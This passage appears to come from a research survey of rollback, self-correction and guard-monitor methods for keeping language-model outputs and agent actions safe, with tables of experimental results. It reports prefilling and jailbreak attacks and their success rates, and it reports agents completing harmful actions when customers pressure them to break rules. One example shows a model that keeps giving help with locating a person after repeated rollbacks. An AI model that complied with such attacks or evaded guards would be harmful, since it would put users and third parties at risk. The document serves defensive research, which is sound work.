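The RECAP training method teaches models to recover from misleading initial reasoning without deleting it. During training, some harmful prompts come with unsafe reasoning already written, and some harmless prompts come with reasoning that leads towards a refusal. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to depart from the supplied reasoning to score well. Average safety scores were 12.3 percentage points higher on direct harmful requests and 21.0 points higher on disguised ones than with the same reinforcement learning without supplied reasoning. Helpfulness on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones was 7.8 points higher.

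RECAP takes its bad openings from other models, whereas *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses failures of the model being trained. During training, a streaming guard finds the first unsafe token in the model's reasoning, and the system stores the text up to that point. The system later makes the model continue from there and rewards it if the final answer is safe. Despite the method's name, the model never deletes any text. On disguised harmful requests from one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model responded safely 91.3% of the time after Self-ReSET training, compared with 74.9% for the paper's own version of RECAP and 48.1% before training.

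The researchers then tested recovery from unsafe reasoning of different lengths. The table gives the percentage of safe final answers.

| Unsafe reasoning in the context | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | After Self-ReSET | Qwen3-8B, before | After Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 13.7 | 74.8 | 7.5 | 87.7 |
| 250 tokens | 11.5 | 55.0 | 5.7 | 84.9 |
| 750 tokens | 9.2 | 44.3 | 7.5 | 84.9 |
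| All of it | 8.4 | 39.7 | 2.8 | 81.1 |

Training helped both models greatly, but the first recovered much less often from a long failure than from a short one. A third model's recovery rate fell from 82.1% to 63.4% over the same range of failure lengths. Such models would benefit from retracting early, and possibly from clearing the failed text from the context as CARE does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unsafe text can help the model write a safer response after a reset, but they did not compare keeping the text with erasing it.

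Detecting a failure may be harder than correcting it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers made Llama-3.3-70B drift off topic by altering its internal state, then had the unaltered model continue from the beginning of that text. It corrected itself in only 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, but about 95% of those corrections succeeded. This experiment did not test safety, but the reset experiments show a similar pattern. Outside deliberate attacks, responses after a reset were almost always safe, and the benefit appeared only after preference training made resets common. When unsafe reasoning looked like a series of reasonable steps, even models trained with Self-ReSET recovered only 23.5% and 37% of the time.

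### Records of failure in the model's weights

These methods change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it behaves differently in situations similar to those where it failed. They do not keep a list of failures to consult during generation.

RLBF has the closest equivalent to a solver's record of forbidden combinations. The harmful passages inserted into the supervised examples are known in advance, so during reinforcement learning the critic can check whether the model writes one of them again. Sel, Keshava and colleagues describe how a repeat could be penalized, either by reducing the reward for the whole response or by adding a term to the training update that directly lowers the probability of the passage. They did not test how much either penalty contributes.

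A penalty of this kind can partly solve the paraphrase problem, because a change in the weights can also make similar wordings less likely. But nobody chooses how far the effect spreads, and it might reach harmless text that resembles the violation. The system also can't look up the resulting record of the violation, attach conditions to it or withdraw it when a reviewer overturns the critic's verdict. Creating these records is also slow, since training each RLBF model took about 800 GPU hours, so a failure in one response can't help with the next attempt at the same response.

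During training, Self-ReSET stores up to 256 unsafe openings, replacing the oldest with new ones because the model's typical mistakes change as it learns. It stores an opening only after the guard flags two tokens in a row. In a test on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, 94.2% of those flagged under this rule were unsafe, but the guard missed 904 unsafe ones. That trade is sensible for a record of failures, since a missed failure only loses one training example, whereas a false alarm teaches the model the wrong lesson. A solver's nogoods prevent the search from entering a bad state again, but Self-ReSET deliberately returns the model to its stored unsafe openings so that it can learn to recover from them.

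Later training can overwrite what a model has learned. Sel, Li and colleagues trained a BSAFE model further on 100 harmful examples, then attacked it by supplying the openings of harmful responses. The attacks succeeded 80.3% of the time when they protected only the model's behaviour in its first few tokens, and 7.7% of the time when they protected its behaviour wherever the original BSAFE model was likely to retract.

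## Safety experiments with a monitor that rewinds the model

A model trained to retract text can recover only from the failures it detects, and in several experiments detection was the weak point. A separate guard model can instead check the text during generation and trigger a rollback when it flags a violation, so the generating model needs no extra training. CARE, which Hu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, works this way. Their experiments also compare going back further with retrying more often.

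### How CARE deletes and rewrites text

With a buffer of $b = 40$ tokens, CARE works as follows:

1. The newest 40 tokens stay hidden from the user, and the guard checks the whole response after every 20 new tokens.
2. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system deletes the hidden tokens from the buffer and the KV cache.
3. The model receives a separate prompt with the user's request and the failed response. The prompt asks for a brief self-criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
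4. The system puts this critique at the start of the new buffer, and the model continues from it until the buffer is full. If the critique is longer than 40 tokens, the system cuts it off there.
5. The guard checks the result. If it is still unsafe, the system returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of retries.

If every retry fails, generation continues, so a harmful response can still reach the user. Hu and colleagues suggest that a later version could refuse at that point.

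The failed text stays in the context while the model writes the critique, then is removed before the model writes the rest of the response, leaving only the critique in its place. This is similar to Gumaan's remedy for tool calls, which replaced the failed call with a short description of what went wrong. The user also sees the critique. Although Hu and colleagues call the process invisible to the user, their published examples contain apologies for a "previous response" that the user never saw.

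### Limits set by streaming

Once a token leaves the buffer, the user may have read it, so CARE never goes back more than $b$ tokens. It often can't reach that far before the violation, which can be almost 20 tokens old by the next check. Even with a guard that never misses a violation, CARE can rewrite only about 20 to 40 tokens of the text before it.

That is enough for the sourdough answer, where the insult began a few words before the detection point. It is too little for the fake restaurant reviews if the agreement to write them came 150 tokens before detection, because the user has already read the agreement and most of the first two reviews. Reaching the agreement would take a buffer of more than 150 tokens, and every user, including those with harmless questions, would have to wait for it to fill.

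Other systems also limit how far they rewind, but they measure the distance differently. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a method that generates 32 tokens at a time and asks the model whether the text is harmful. If it is, the system discards those tokens and samples again from the last checkpoint. Otherwise, it moves the checkpoint forward. *C-SafeGen* (2026) goes back to the end of the last complete claim so the model doesn't resume halfway through one. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026) suggests deleting text the user has already seen and showing that it was deleted. This removes the limit on distance, but the user may already have read the harmful text.

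Faster guards can make better use of a short buffer. Hu and colleagues considered a check after every token to require too much computation. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) stores its own state and processes only the newest token at each step. On one H100 processor, it checked 64 responses at once in 23.7 milliseconds per step, or 0.37 milliseconds per token. It can score one token while the generator produces the next, so it adds delay only when it is slower than the generator. If a guard checked every token and reported a violation immediately, a 40-token buffer would always reach back to almost 40 tokens before the violation.

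### Longer buffers or more retries

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of using extra waiting time, both with the self-critique. They measured the delay in waiting tokens, counting $b$ to fill the first buffer and another $b$ for every rollback. One series of tests allowed a single retry and lengthened the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens. The other kept the buffer short and raised the number of retries from 1 to 28.

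The harmful response rate soon levelled off at about 4.5% as retries increased, but longer buffers reduced it to about 1% at 120 waiting tokens, where it was still falling. Response quality declined gradually with both more retries and longer buffers.

Thrashing, in which a search repeats the same failure because it never revises the cause, would produce this pattern. If a prefix had a value of just 0.1, nine independent attempts would all fail 39% of the time, but 28 would all fail only 5%. If many of the remaining failures had started from such prefixes, the rate would have kept falling, so most of them probably started from prefixes with values much closer to zero.

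The guard may have contributed to this, because it evaluates the whole response at every check. Text that passed earlier checks can look harmful once more of the response is available. If that text has already left the buffer, the guard may reject every new attempt, whatever it contains.

In one published example, the model fails repeatedly within a single answer. A user asks how to find out where a girl he likes lives. The system rolls back three times, and each time the model apologises and then starts another list of much the same suggestions, including asking her directly, asking mutual friends and looking at social media. The apologies change the tone, but the model keeps answering the original question, and the final version still says that mutual friends might provide her contact information.

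The comparison does not isolate the effect of distance, however. A longer buffer also changes three other things:

- **The critique.** The system cuts the critique off at the end of the buffer. In a 20-token buffer, the required opening phrase leaves little room for any criticism. A 60-token buffer has room for the critique and the start of a safer answer.
- **The guard's evidence.** The first check comes after 10 tokens with the shortest buffer and after 30 with the longest. The guard's instructions exclude vague or very short instances of harm, so it may classify the longer text more reliably.
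- **Access to the opening.** If the guard reports a violation within the first 60 tokens, a 60-token buffer still contains the whole response. The rollback is then a complete restart, which gives the model another chance to refuse at the opening.

The paper is also inconsistent about the starting buffer, which is 40 tokens for both series in the text but 20 tokens for the retry series in the figure's caption. The average wait of 120 tokens is also hard to explain. With a 60-token buffer, it would require an average of one rollback per response, yet only about one response in eight was harmful without intervention. The 120 tokens may instead be the delay for a response with one rollback.

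Another of the paper's experiments allows a comparison without the critique. With a 40-token buffer and plain resampling, a version limited to one rollback left 10.72% of responses harmful, and a version with up to five retries left 10.06%. The difference was only 0.66 percentage points, even though the first version also stopped checking after its rollback and so could not correct later violations.

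A cleaner test would keep the guard's schedule and the critique length fixed and vary only the number of deleted tokens. Researchers could then use the expected-cost rule to predict the best rewind distance for each response, whereas CARE uses one distance for all of them.

### What the self-critique contributes

Hu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the critique separately, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and prompts from BeaverTails. All four versions deleted 40 tokens and allowed up to five retries. GPT-4o judged quality by comparing each response with one of its own.

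| Text after the rollback | Harmful responses | Quality score | Average waiting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Fixed apology, then normal generation | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Critique without the fixed opening | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Critique with the fixed opening | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

The fixed apology does not describe what went wrong, yet it achieved 72% of the full critique's improvement over plain resampling. Most of the benefit therefore came from interrupting the response with words that people usually follow with a change of direction. The exact phrase mattered little, since starting the critique with "...wait..." gave a rate of 4.44%. Describing the failure helped further, but this test only modestly supports recording the cause in detail.

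The critique also reduced the delay because the system needed fewer retries. The waiting times correspond to 0.65 retries per response with plain resampling and 0.43 with the full critique. If every response that stayed harmful under plain resampling had used all five retries, those responses would account for 0.50 of the 0.65, so most of the retries would have gone to responses that failed anyway.

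The 12.28% rate without intervention comes from a separate pilot study. The pilot used the same model and classifier, but its prompts are unspecified. They were probably the same too, since the main results reuse another figure from the pilot, so the comparison is reasonable. On that basis, rollback with plain resampling prevented less than a fifth of the harmful responses.

A greater concern is that the guard that triggered the rollbacks also judged the final responses. The system kept retrying until this guard accepted the text, so some of the improvement could come from harmful wording that the guard misses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, which shares several authors with the CARE paper, reduces this concern by using other models as judges. It tests CARE with a streaming guard on a different model, Qwen3-4B, again with 40 tokens and five retries.

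| Mode and judge | Safe responses without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 85.7% |
| Direct answers, WildGuard | 64.7% | 95.7% |
| With written reasoning, Qwen3-235B | 43.8% | 72.0% |
| With written reasoning, WildGuard | 59.0% | 88.9% |

The improvement is large under both judges, so one classifier's errors do not explain it. Quality scores also rose, from 50.0 to 66.4 for direct answers. The average wait was 70.1 tokens for direct answers and 101.0 when the model wrote out its reasoning. The test did not include plain resampling, so it doesn't separate the effect of the rollback from that of the critique.

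### Keeping a correction after the rollback

CARE can also change the model's token probabilities after a rollback, using contrastive decoding. At each step, it takes the model's scores for the possible next tokens and subtracts $\alpha$ times a second model's scores. The second model here had no safety restrictions and a prompt that encouraged bad behaviour, so the subtraction makes its preferred tokens less likely.

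When Hu and colleagues applied the correction to every token at full strength, the harmful response rate fell to 6.55%, but the quality score dropped to 0.01. When they applied it only after a rollback, the rate was 4.57% and the quality score was 49.63. Limiting the correction to responses that had triggered an alarm preserved most of the quality.

In the full version of CARE, this correction ends when the new buffer is complete, and the guard continues its checks. A single-intervention variant rolls back once, then applies the correction to the rest of the response without further checks.

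| Strength $\alpha$ | Harmful, full version | Harmful, single intervention | Quality, full version | Quality, single intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06% | 10.72% | 58.34 | 57.44 |
| 0.5 | 9.17% | 9.53% | 57.70 | 57.78 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 9.57% | 54.53 | 51.02 |
| 1 | 4.57% | 3.54% | 49.63 | 45.41 |

At full strength, one rollback with a lasting correction was safer than repeated rollbacks with temporary ones. This may be because each temporary correction ends after 40 tokens, when the model returns to its original probabilities and can drift back towards the same violation. At lower strengths, the extra checks that come with repeated rollbacks were more useful than a lasting correction.

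The variant also reduced the average wait at full strength from 57.71 tokens to 39.91, because the system does not hold back text that it will not check. The lasting correction lowered quality, and the system would not detect a second violation.

### Choosing the rollback step from accumulated risk

CARE deletes the same number of tokens no matter how far back the decisive step was. *RBCBF*, a method from ICML 2026, instead chooses which step to roll back to. It treats a violation as the result of risk accumulated along the prefix, combines the risk from different steps, and picks the rollback step from the prefixes that contributed decisively. It then adjusts the model's next-token probabilities to satisfy several rules at once.

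Combining risk over the whole prefix could help when no single step causes the violation. If the value of a response fell from 0.9 to 0.1 in eight equal steps, a detector that looks for one sharp drop would find nothing, but a running total would show that half of the fall had happened by the fourth step.

The method's name refers to a control barrier function, which control engineers use to keep a machine within safe limits. This is a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The controller must satisfy

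$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\beta(h),$$

where $\beta$ increases with $h$ and $\beta(0) = 0$. The machine may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, so it never crosses. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies this to language models by treating the model's internal state as the machine's state and using learned safety classifiers as the barrier functions. RBCBF applies its correction to the token probabilities instead.

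According to its abstract, RBCBF produced fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods on prompts designed to defeat safety training, and violations recurred substantially less often. The abstract gives no formula or figures. Recurrence is a useful measure because the rate of harmful final responses does not distinguish a model that repeats one violation from a model that commits several different ones. But RBCBF changes both the rollback point and the probabilities, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of the rollback point. Measuring that effect would require a test with the same probability correction and a fixed rollback distance.

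### Searching before the text becomes final

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, rewinds many times before it adds anything to the response. The model explores a tree of possible continuations, in which each branch is a short sequence of tokens, and judges each explored continuation as harmful or harmless. The system uses these judgements to update the scores of the branches that led there. It then rewinds to the end of the confirmed text and explores again, favouring branches with good scores and those it has rarely tried. Eventually it adds the most-visited branch to the response. Like CARE, RAIN cannot return to an early decision once it has confirmed that text.

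RAIN partly addresses the paraphrase problem by lowering the scores of branches that are similar in meaning to one that scored badly. In the paper's example, a bad score for "To rob a bank" also lowers the score of "For robbing". Because RAIN lowers the scores of these branches instead of banning them, later evidence can correct the scores.

Sharing scores in this way had a modest effect. On prompts containing text optimised to defeat the model's safety training, attacks succeeded 19% of the time with the full method and 22% without score sharing. The success rate rose to 27% when the researchers also removed two features that encouraged the search to try new branches.

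They also compared RAIN with sampling 500 complete responses and letting the model choose the best one. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmless.

| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 64.4% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| Best of 500 | 64.4% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| RAIN | 69.3% | 86.6% | 97.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the weak results of repeated sampling to the enormous number of possible responses. Difficulty choosing a harmless one from the samples may have mattered more. Most single responses were already harmless, so 500 samples would usually include a harmless one. But both 7-billion-parameter models judged harmfulness correctly only 52% of the time. The 30-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time and benefited much more from RAIN. RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation, far less time than generating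 500 responses.

### Steering to a safe action

Rollback works only if the system can undo the failed step. An agent that drives a car or spends money often can't, just as a chat system can't make a user forget displayed text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that checks each action before the agent performs it and replaces dangerous actions with safe ones.

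Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns a value that differs from the value of a prefix. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to failure, with negative numbers for states that have already failed. The safety value of a starting state is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible ways of acting. It measures how far from failure the agent can stay at its closest approach if it does everything possible to avoid failing. If the result is negative, failure is unavoidable. For ordinary text, this definition would almost never raise an alarm, because nearly every prefix has some safe ending. It suits driving better, since a car can really be too close to an obstacle to avoid it.

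In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs using only text descriptions of the road. A version with exact information about the car's position did so in 85.2% of runs, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 39.5%. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence, as it identified only 56% of the proposed actions from which its own recovery would fail.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a shopping agent that had to get a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. In one run, an unprotected agent removed cheap items first and ended at $118.98. ReGuard chose which items to remove based on their effect on the final total and ended at $40.94. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

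The driving tests also included a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. When this monitor stopped the car, the measured failure rate was the lowest because the simulation ended before any collision, but the success rate did not improve. A low harmful response rate can be misleading in the same way if a system achieves it by refusing everything.

The researchers then combined the monitor with a separate policy for steering to safety. That policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it controlled the car throughout, but it added little when it took over only after the monitor's alarm, because the car was often already too close to an obstacle for steering to help. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together, so it intervened early enough for its own recovery policy to work.

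## Experiments with conflict analysis and failure records in language-model search

CARE rewinds a fixed distance and keeps only a short self-criticism from the failed attempt. A constraint solver would work out which choices caused the failure, return to the latest of them and record the combination that failed. Researchers have recently applied parts of that procedure to language models, mostly for arithmetic, planning and tool use, where a program can check at least some of the steps.

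### How CORE finds and records a conflict

*CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies conflict-directed backjumping to a model's reasoning and adds a memory of past conflicts, as in clause learning. The model writes one decision at a time, such as an arithmetic operation or a move in a plan. Each decision is a record with an identifier, a type, a value and a list of the earlier decisions it depends on. A separate program, the controller, keeps the current list of decisions.

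The controller converts each decision to a standard key so that it can match the same decision across attempts. It normalises numbers, variable names and the order of operands where order doesn't matter, so 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 get the same key. The key also includes the decision's type and dependencies, because the same operation can have different consequences in a different context.

A verifier checks each new decision and returns "pass", "unknown" or "fail". With "fail" it also returns a conflict core, a set of decisions that no valid solution contains together. This is a nogood in the solver's sense. The search then works as follows:

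1. The model proposes several candidates for the next decision. The controller skips any candidate that would complete a recorded core, without calling the verifier.
2. The verifier checks the first remaining candidate. If the result is "pass" or "unknown", the controller adds the decision to the list.
3. If the result is "fail", the controller tries to shrink the core by dropping one member at a time. It accepts a smaller core only if the verifier certifies it again.
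4. The controller records the core and deletes any longer recorded core that contains it.
5. It goes back to the point just before the latest decision in the core, marks that decision as tried, and asks the model for another.

After a jump, the prompt contains the remaining decisions and only the cores relevant to the next decision. It omits the failed text, so the model cannot copy its wording.

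In one example, the model has to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6. It first computes 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 6, and then 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 10 = 14. Chronological backtracking would try other final operations, then other second ones, but all would fail because no combination of 4, 4 and 6 makes 24. The verifier can establish this by trying every combination. It returns a core that contains only the first decision, so the controller jumps straight back to that decision. The model can then find 6 / (1 − 3/4) = 24.

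Sometimes every option for a decision fails, each for its own reason. CORE then combines the reasons much as Prosser's method does. If $A$ is the set of options and $C_a$ is the core that rules out option $a$, the combined core is

$$C = \bigcup_{a \in A} \big(C_a \setminus \{a\}\big).$$

In the earlier colouring example, red fails for $X_5$ because $X_1$ is red, and blue fails because $X_2$ is blue, so the combined core is $X_1$ = red and $X_2$ = blue. This core is valid only if $A$ includes every legal option. If a language model has proposed red four times and never tried blue, blue might still work. When the verifier cannot certify that the search has covered every option, the controller goes back only one step.

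### What the proof requires

Song and colleagues prove that CORE never discards a valid solution and finds one whenever one exists. The proof assumes that every recorded core is sound, that the verifier never rejects a step that could lead to a valid solution, and that the final check accepts exactly the valid solutions. It also assumes a finite number of options and steps, a model that eventually proposes every legal option, and a search with no budget limit.

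The language-model experiments did not meet all of these conditions. The model proposed four candidates per decision, and the search stopped after 32 verifier calls or 16,384 generated tokens. A weaker guarantee still holds, which is that a sound core never excludes a valid solution.

A single failure does not make it sound to rule out a combination of decisions, because a different continuation might have succeeded. Suppose a planner puts block C on block B and then fails to pick up B. A valid plan could contain both decisions if it moved C away in between. Recording them as a conflict would therefore exclude good plans unless the keys capture whether C is still on B. Song and colleagues say they still need to audit the cores from their experiments for soundness.

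They distinguish cores by how the verifier obtains them. A solver or a type checker can return an exact core. A system can also propose a core and accept it only after a sound checker has ruled out every solution that contains it. If a language model only names a likely cause, the system should treat the core as a soft constraint, which makes a choice less likely without banning it. The system should then either try to confirm the core or let it expire.

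A safety rule about ordinary prose usually allows only the last kind. In the fake restaurant review example, a sound core containing only the agreement to write the reviews would require a proof that no acceptable response begins with that agreement. A guard model might rate this as likely, but it cannot prove it.

### What jumping and remembering each contribute

Song and colleagues first tested the search without a language model. They generated 500 graphs of each of four sizes and coloured them with three colours, using an exact verifier. A simple program proposed the colours in the same order for every method. The table gives the median number of verifier calls needed to find a solution.

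| Vertices | Chronological backtracking | Backjumping only | Backjumping and recorded cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| 24 | 95 | 70 | 69 |
| 30 | 223.5 | 147 | 134.5 |
| 36 | 267 | 189 | 173.5 |

On the two larger sizes, backjumping alone produced about 85% of the total saving. Recorded cores helped only when the same conflict recurred. On 30-vertex graphs, they reduced the median from 149.5 to 135 when the proposing program was worse at guessing the right colours, but only from 92 to 90.5 when it was better.

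The advantage was larger on difficult graphs. At 36 vertices, the mean number of calls fell from 546 to 235.4, a bigger drop than in the median. However, chronological backtracking without lookahead is a weak baseline. The test did not include the stronger searches that Chen and van Beek studied, in which adding backjumping did not help on random problems.

Song and colleagues next compared CORE with Tree of Thoughts on five tasks, using two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives Tree of Thoughts' success rate and then CORE's.

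| Task | What a program checks during the search | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | Arithmetic in the model's equations | 82.0% → 83.8% | 93.2% → 93.8% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | Algebraic steps it can parse | 55.4% → 58.6% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| Making 24 | Every operation | 88.0% → 92.0% | 88.5% → 91.5% |
| Stacking blocks | Every move | 67.0% → 73.0% | 69.5% → 74.5% |
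| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | Syntax and public tests | 70.1% → 72.0% | 75.0% → 76.2% |

CORE also used about 40% fewer verifier calls. The gains were largest in stacking blocks and making 24, where a program could check every step. They were smallest in school maths and programming, where the verifier returned "unknown" for reasoning in plain words and for tests that failed on unfinished programs. This suggests that CORE would help less with a safety rule that no program can check. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and some gains are very small, such as the 1.9-point difference on HumanEval, which is three problems out of 164.

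The two maths results are also uncertain. The published algorithm keeps searching when the final check rejects an answer, and for these tasks that check compares the answer with the correct one. The paper does not say whether the experiments worked this way. If they did, CORE could discard wrong answers using information unavailable in normal use.

Removing parts of CORE shows what each one contributed. These are averages over the five tasks with Qwen2.5-7B.

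| Version | Decisions per core | Decisions removed per jump | Verifier calls | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CORE | 2.7 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 75.9% |
| Soft cores from guessed causes | 3.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 74.9% |
| No recorded cores | 2.7 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 73.8% |
| No backjumping | 2.8 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 72.9% |
| Every earlier decision counts as a cause | 8.9 | 1.2 | 16.1 | 71.8% |

Counting every earlier decision as a cause removed most of the benefit of backjumping, as constraint theory predicts. The average jump shrank to 1.2 decisions, and the success rate fell below Tree of Thoughts' 72.5%.

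### Revising choices that the model itself rejects

In CORE, a program detects the failures. *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Previti, Vandikas and colleagues, 2026) describes SureGen, a tool that leaves part of this detection to the language model. SureGen fills in a form, such as a laptop configuration, whose fields have to satisfy formal constraints. Before the model fills in each field, a solver computes which values are still possible. The model chooses among them, so the finished form always satisfies the constraints.

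A valid form can still be wrong for the user. Suppose a customer wants a laptop with a standard battery, but the model first chooses an i7 processor. An i7 requires at least 16 GB of memory, and that much memory requires an extended battery, so "extended" is the only value left when the model reaches the battery field. The forward-only version of SureGen selects it and continues.

The backtracking version first asks the model whether any of the remaining values suits the request. If the model answers no, SureGen adds a constraint that excludes all of them. It then removes the latest choices one at a time until the rest are consistent with the new constraint. In this example, it has to undo the processor choice, because every i7 laptop needs an extended battery. With "extended" excluded, the solver can deduce that the laptop needs an i5, 8 GB of memory and integrated graphics.

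In this method, the language model detects the problem and the solver finds its cause. The solver can do this because the constraints specify exactly how the processor affects the battery.

SureGen's record is broader than a solver's usual nogood. Once the model rejects a value, SureGen excludes it for the rest of the search, whatever the other choices are. This limits the number of records. The laptop form has 13 possible values across its five fields but 108 combinations, and a larger form could have far too many combinations to rule out one by one. However, SureGen can also exclude a value that would be acceptable with other choices. If a customer would accept a light laptop with a small disk or a heavy one with a large disk, rejecting large disks for a light laptop would also exclude them for a heavy one. Previti and colleagues say the method works best when each preference concerns a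 single field.

The SureGen experiments tested backtracking with gpt-oss-120b on 35 configuration and constraint problems with up to 66 variables. In one test, each problem was paired with a request that no valid form could satisfy. SureGen correctly reported 33 of the 35 as impossible. In the other two, the model failed to detect that none of the remaining values suited the request.

The second test used 98 requests. On each one, both versions had reached at least one field where the model rejected every remaining value. Two judge models checked whether each finished form conflicted with its request.

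| Judge | Conflicting forms, pressing on | Conflicting forms, backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, the same model that filled in the forms | 92 of 98 | 13 of 98 |
| gpt-5.5 | 90 of 98 | 14 of 98 |

The close agreement makes it unlikely that the improvement comes only from a model approving its own work. But the high failure rate without backtracking is largely due to how the researchers selected the requests. The result measures how often backtracking repairs a conflict the model has noticed, and gives little evidence of how common such conflicts are. The paper also does not report how often SureGen wrongly declares a reasonable request impossible, the likely harm when a false rejection lasts for the whole search.

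For safety, the question about the remaining values resembles a guard model's judgement, since both can apply to standards that no program can check. The other half of the method, the solver, has no equivalent for ordinary prose. No solver can calculate that, once the model has agreed to write restaurant reviews by invented diners, every possible third review is unacceptable.

### Checking tool calls before they run

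Developers can turn some safety rules into programs, especially rules about the order of an agent's actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, a system for enforcing such rules. One of its rules requires a shop's customer-service agent to identify a customer before looking up an order. In the formal version, an earlier identification call must have succeeded, and its result must match the order's owner. A solver checks each proposed call against the agent's history and information such as the order's owner before the system runs it.

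Agent-C uses the grammar of a tool call to choose where to roll back to. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, it erases that argument. If the completed call breaks a safety rule, it erases everything back to the tool's name. For example, if the customer has not been identified, changing the order number would not fix the violation. The grammatical boundary is also the decision that has to change, because returning to the tool's name lets the model call the identification tool instead.

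The system records little about each failure. It makes the tokens that caused the violation less likely on the next attempt. If it runs out of attempts, it adds an error message to the model's context.

The experiments used simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The researchers used Qwen3-8B to compare rolling back inside the tool call with discarding the model's output and prompting it again.

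| Method | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Rejected tokens, shop | Rejected tokens, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback inside the call | 42.1% | 39.3% | 18 | 23 |
| Prompting again | 36.5% | 36.7% | 257 | 498 |

Rejected-token counts are averages per use of the agent. Both versions obeyed every formal rule in every task, so the finer rollback made the agent more efficient and more useful but no safer. Part of the difference may come from the grammar, since only the first version uses it to restrict tokens during generation.

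Stronger models also benefited from the checks. In 17 shop tasks where the customer tried to get the agent to break a rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Its success rate on ordinary shop tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5% with Agent-C.

These guarantees cover only the formal rules and the tool calls. If a developer translates a policy incorrectly, the system will enforce the mistake. It also doesn't check what the agent writes to the customer, so a rule against insults would need another method.

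### Restoring the world and keeping a written lesson

A written record can describe failures that have no formal definition. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version for language-model agents. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a summary of what went wrong, and the summary becomes part of the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights do not change. Compared with strong baselines, *Reflexion* improved success on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. It also improved question answering and programming.

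Reflexion carries a lesson forward but doesn't choose a rollback point, because each new attempt starts from the beginning. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, combine the lesson with a choice of where to return. Their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection or RIR, saves a checkpoint before every action. A language model reviews the agent's progress every few steps, or when the agent asks to go back. If it decides on a rollback, a selector chooses the checkpoint in two stages:

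1. It reads the whole history and proposes a narrow range of checkpoints around the mistake that led to the failure.
2. It compares short descriptions of the states in that range and picks the latest one from which the obstacle is gone.

The system removes known dead ends from the list before the second stage. It also gives the selector the number of times the agent has returned to each checkpoint and instructs it to prefer lower counts. These counts are a simple failure record, since a nonzero count means that returning to that checkpoint has already failed at least once.

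The second-stage rule resembles backjumping, which also keeps as much work as possible while removing the cause of the failure. Here, though, the rule relies on a language model to identify the cause, and there is no proof that the alternatives the rollback discards would have failed.

RIR restores the environment and the agent's context to the chosen checkpoint, but keeps a separate memory of the objective, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. This memory leaves out the agent's current position and possessions, because a rollback would make that information false. The instructions require each cause of failure to include its conditions, because "a bare 'X does not work' bans X everywhere".

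In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet. It searched three cabinets, then mistakenly put a spray bottle on the toilet instead. RIR returned to a point before the agent had picked up the spray bottle and kept the list of what the cabinets contained. The agent then searched the countertop, found the soap bottle and finished the task.

### Results with and without the memory

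Yu and colleagues tested RIR on ALFWorld, on simulated science experiments in ScienceWorld, and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and file handling. The table gives the average success rate across the three benchmarks. GA-Rollback is an earlier method that returns to a previous state when it detects an unreliable step.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
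| No recovery method | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Reflexion | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| GA-Rollback | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| RIR | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

With DeepSeek-V3, both Reflexion and GA-Rollback did worse than the agent with no recovery method. All the methods had the same limit on environment interactions, so an unnecessary rollback used steps the agent could have spent on the task. On ScienceWorld, RIR rolled back about once per task and GA-Rollback about three times.

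Further tests on ScienceWorld separated the choice of checkpoint from the memory.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
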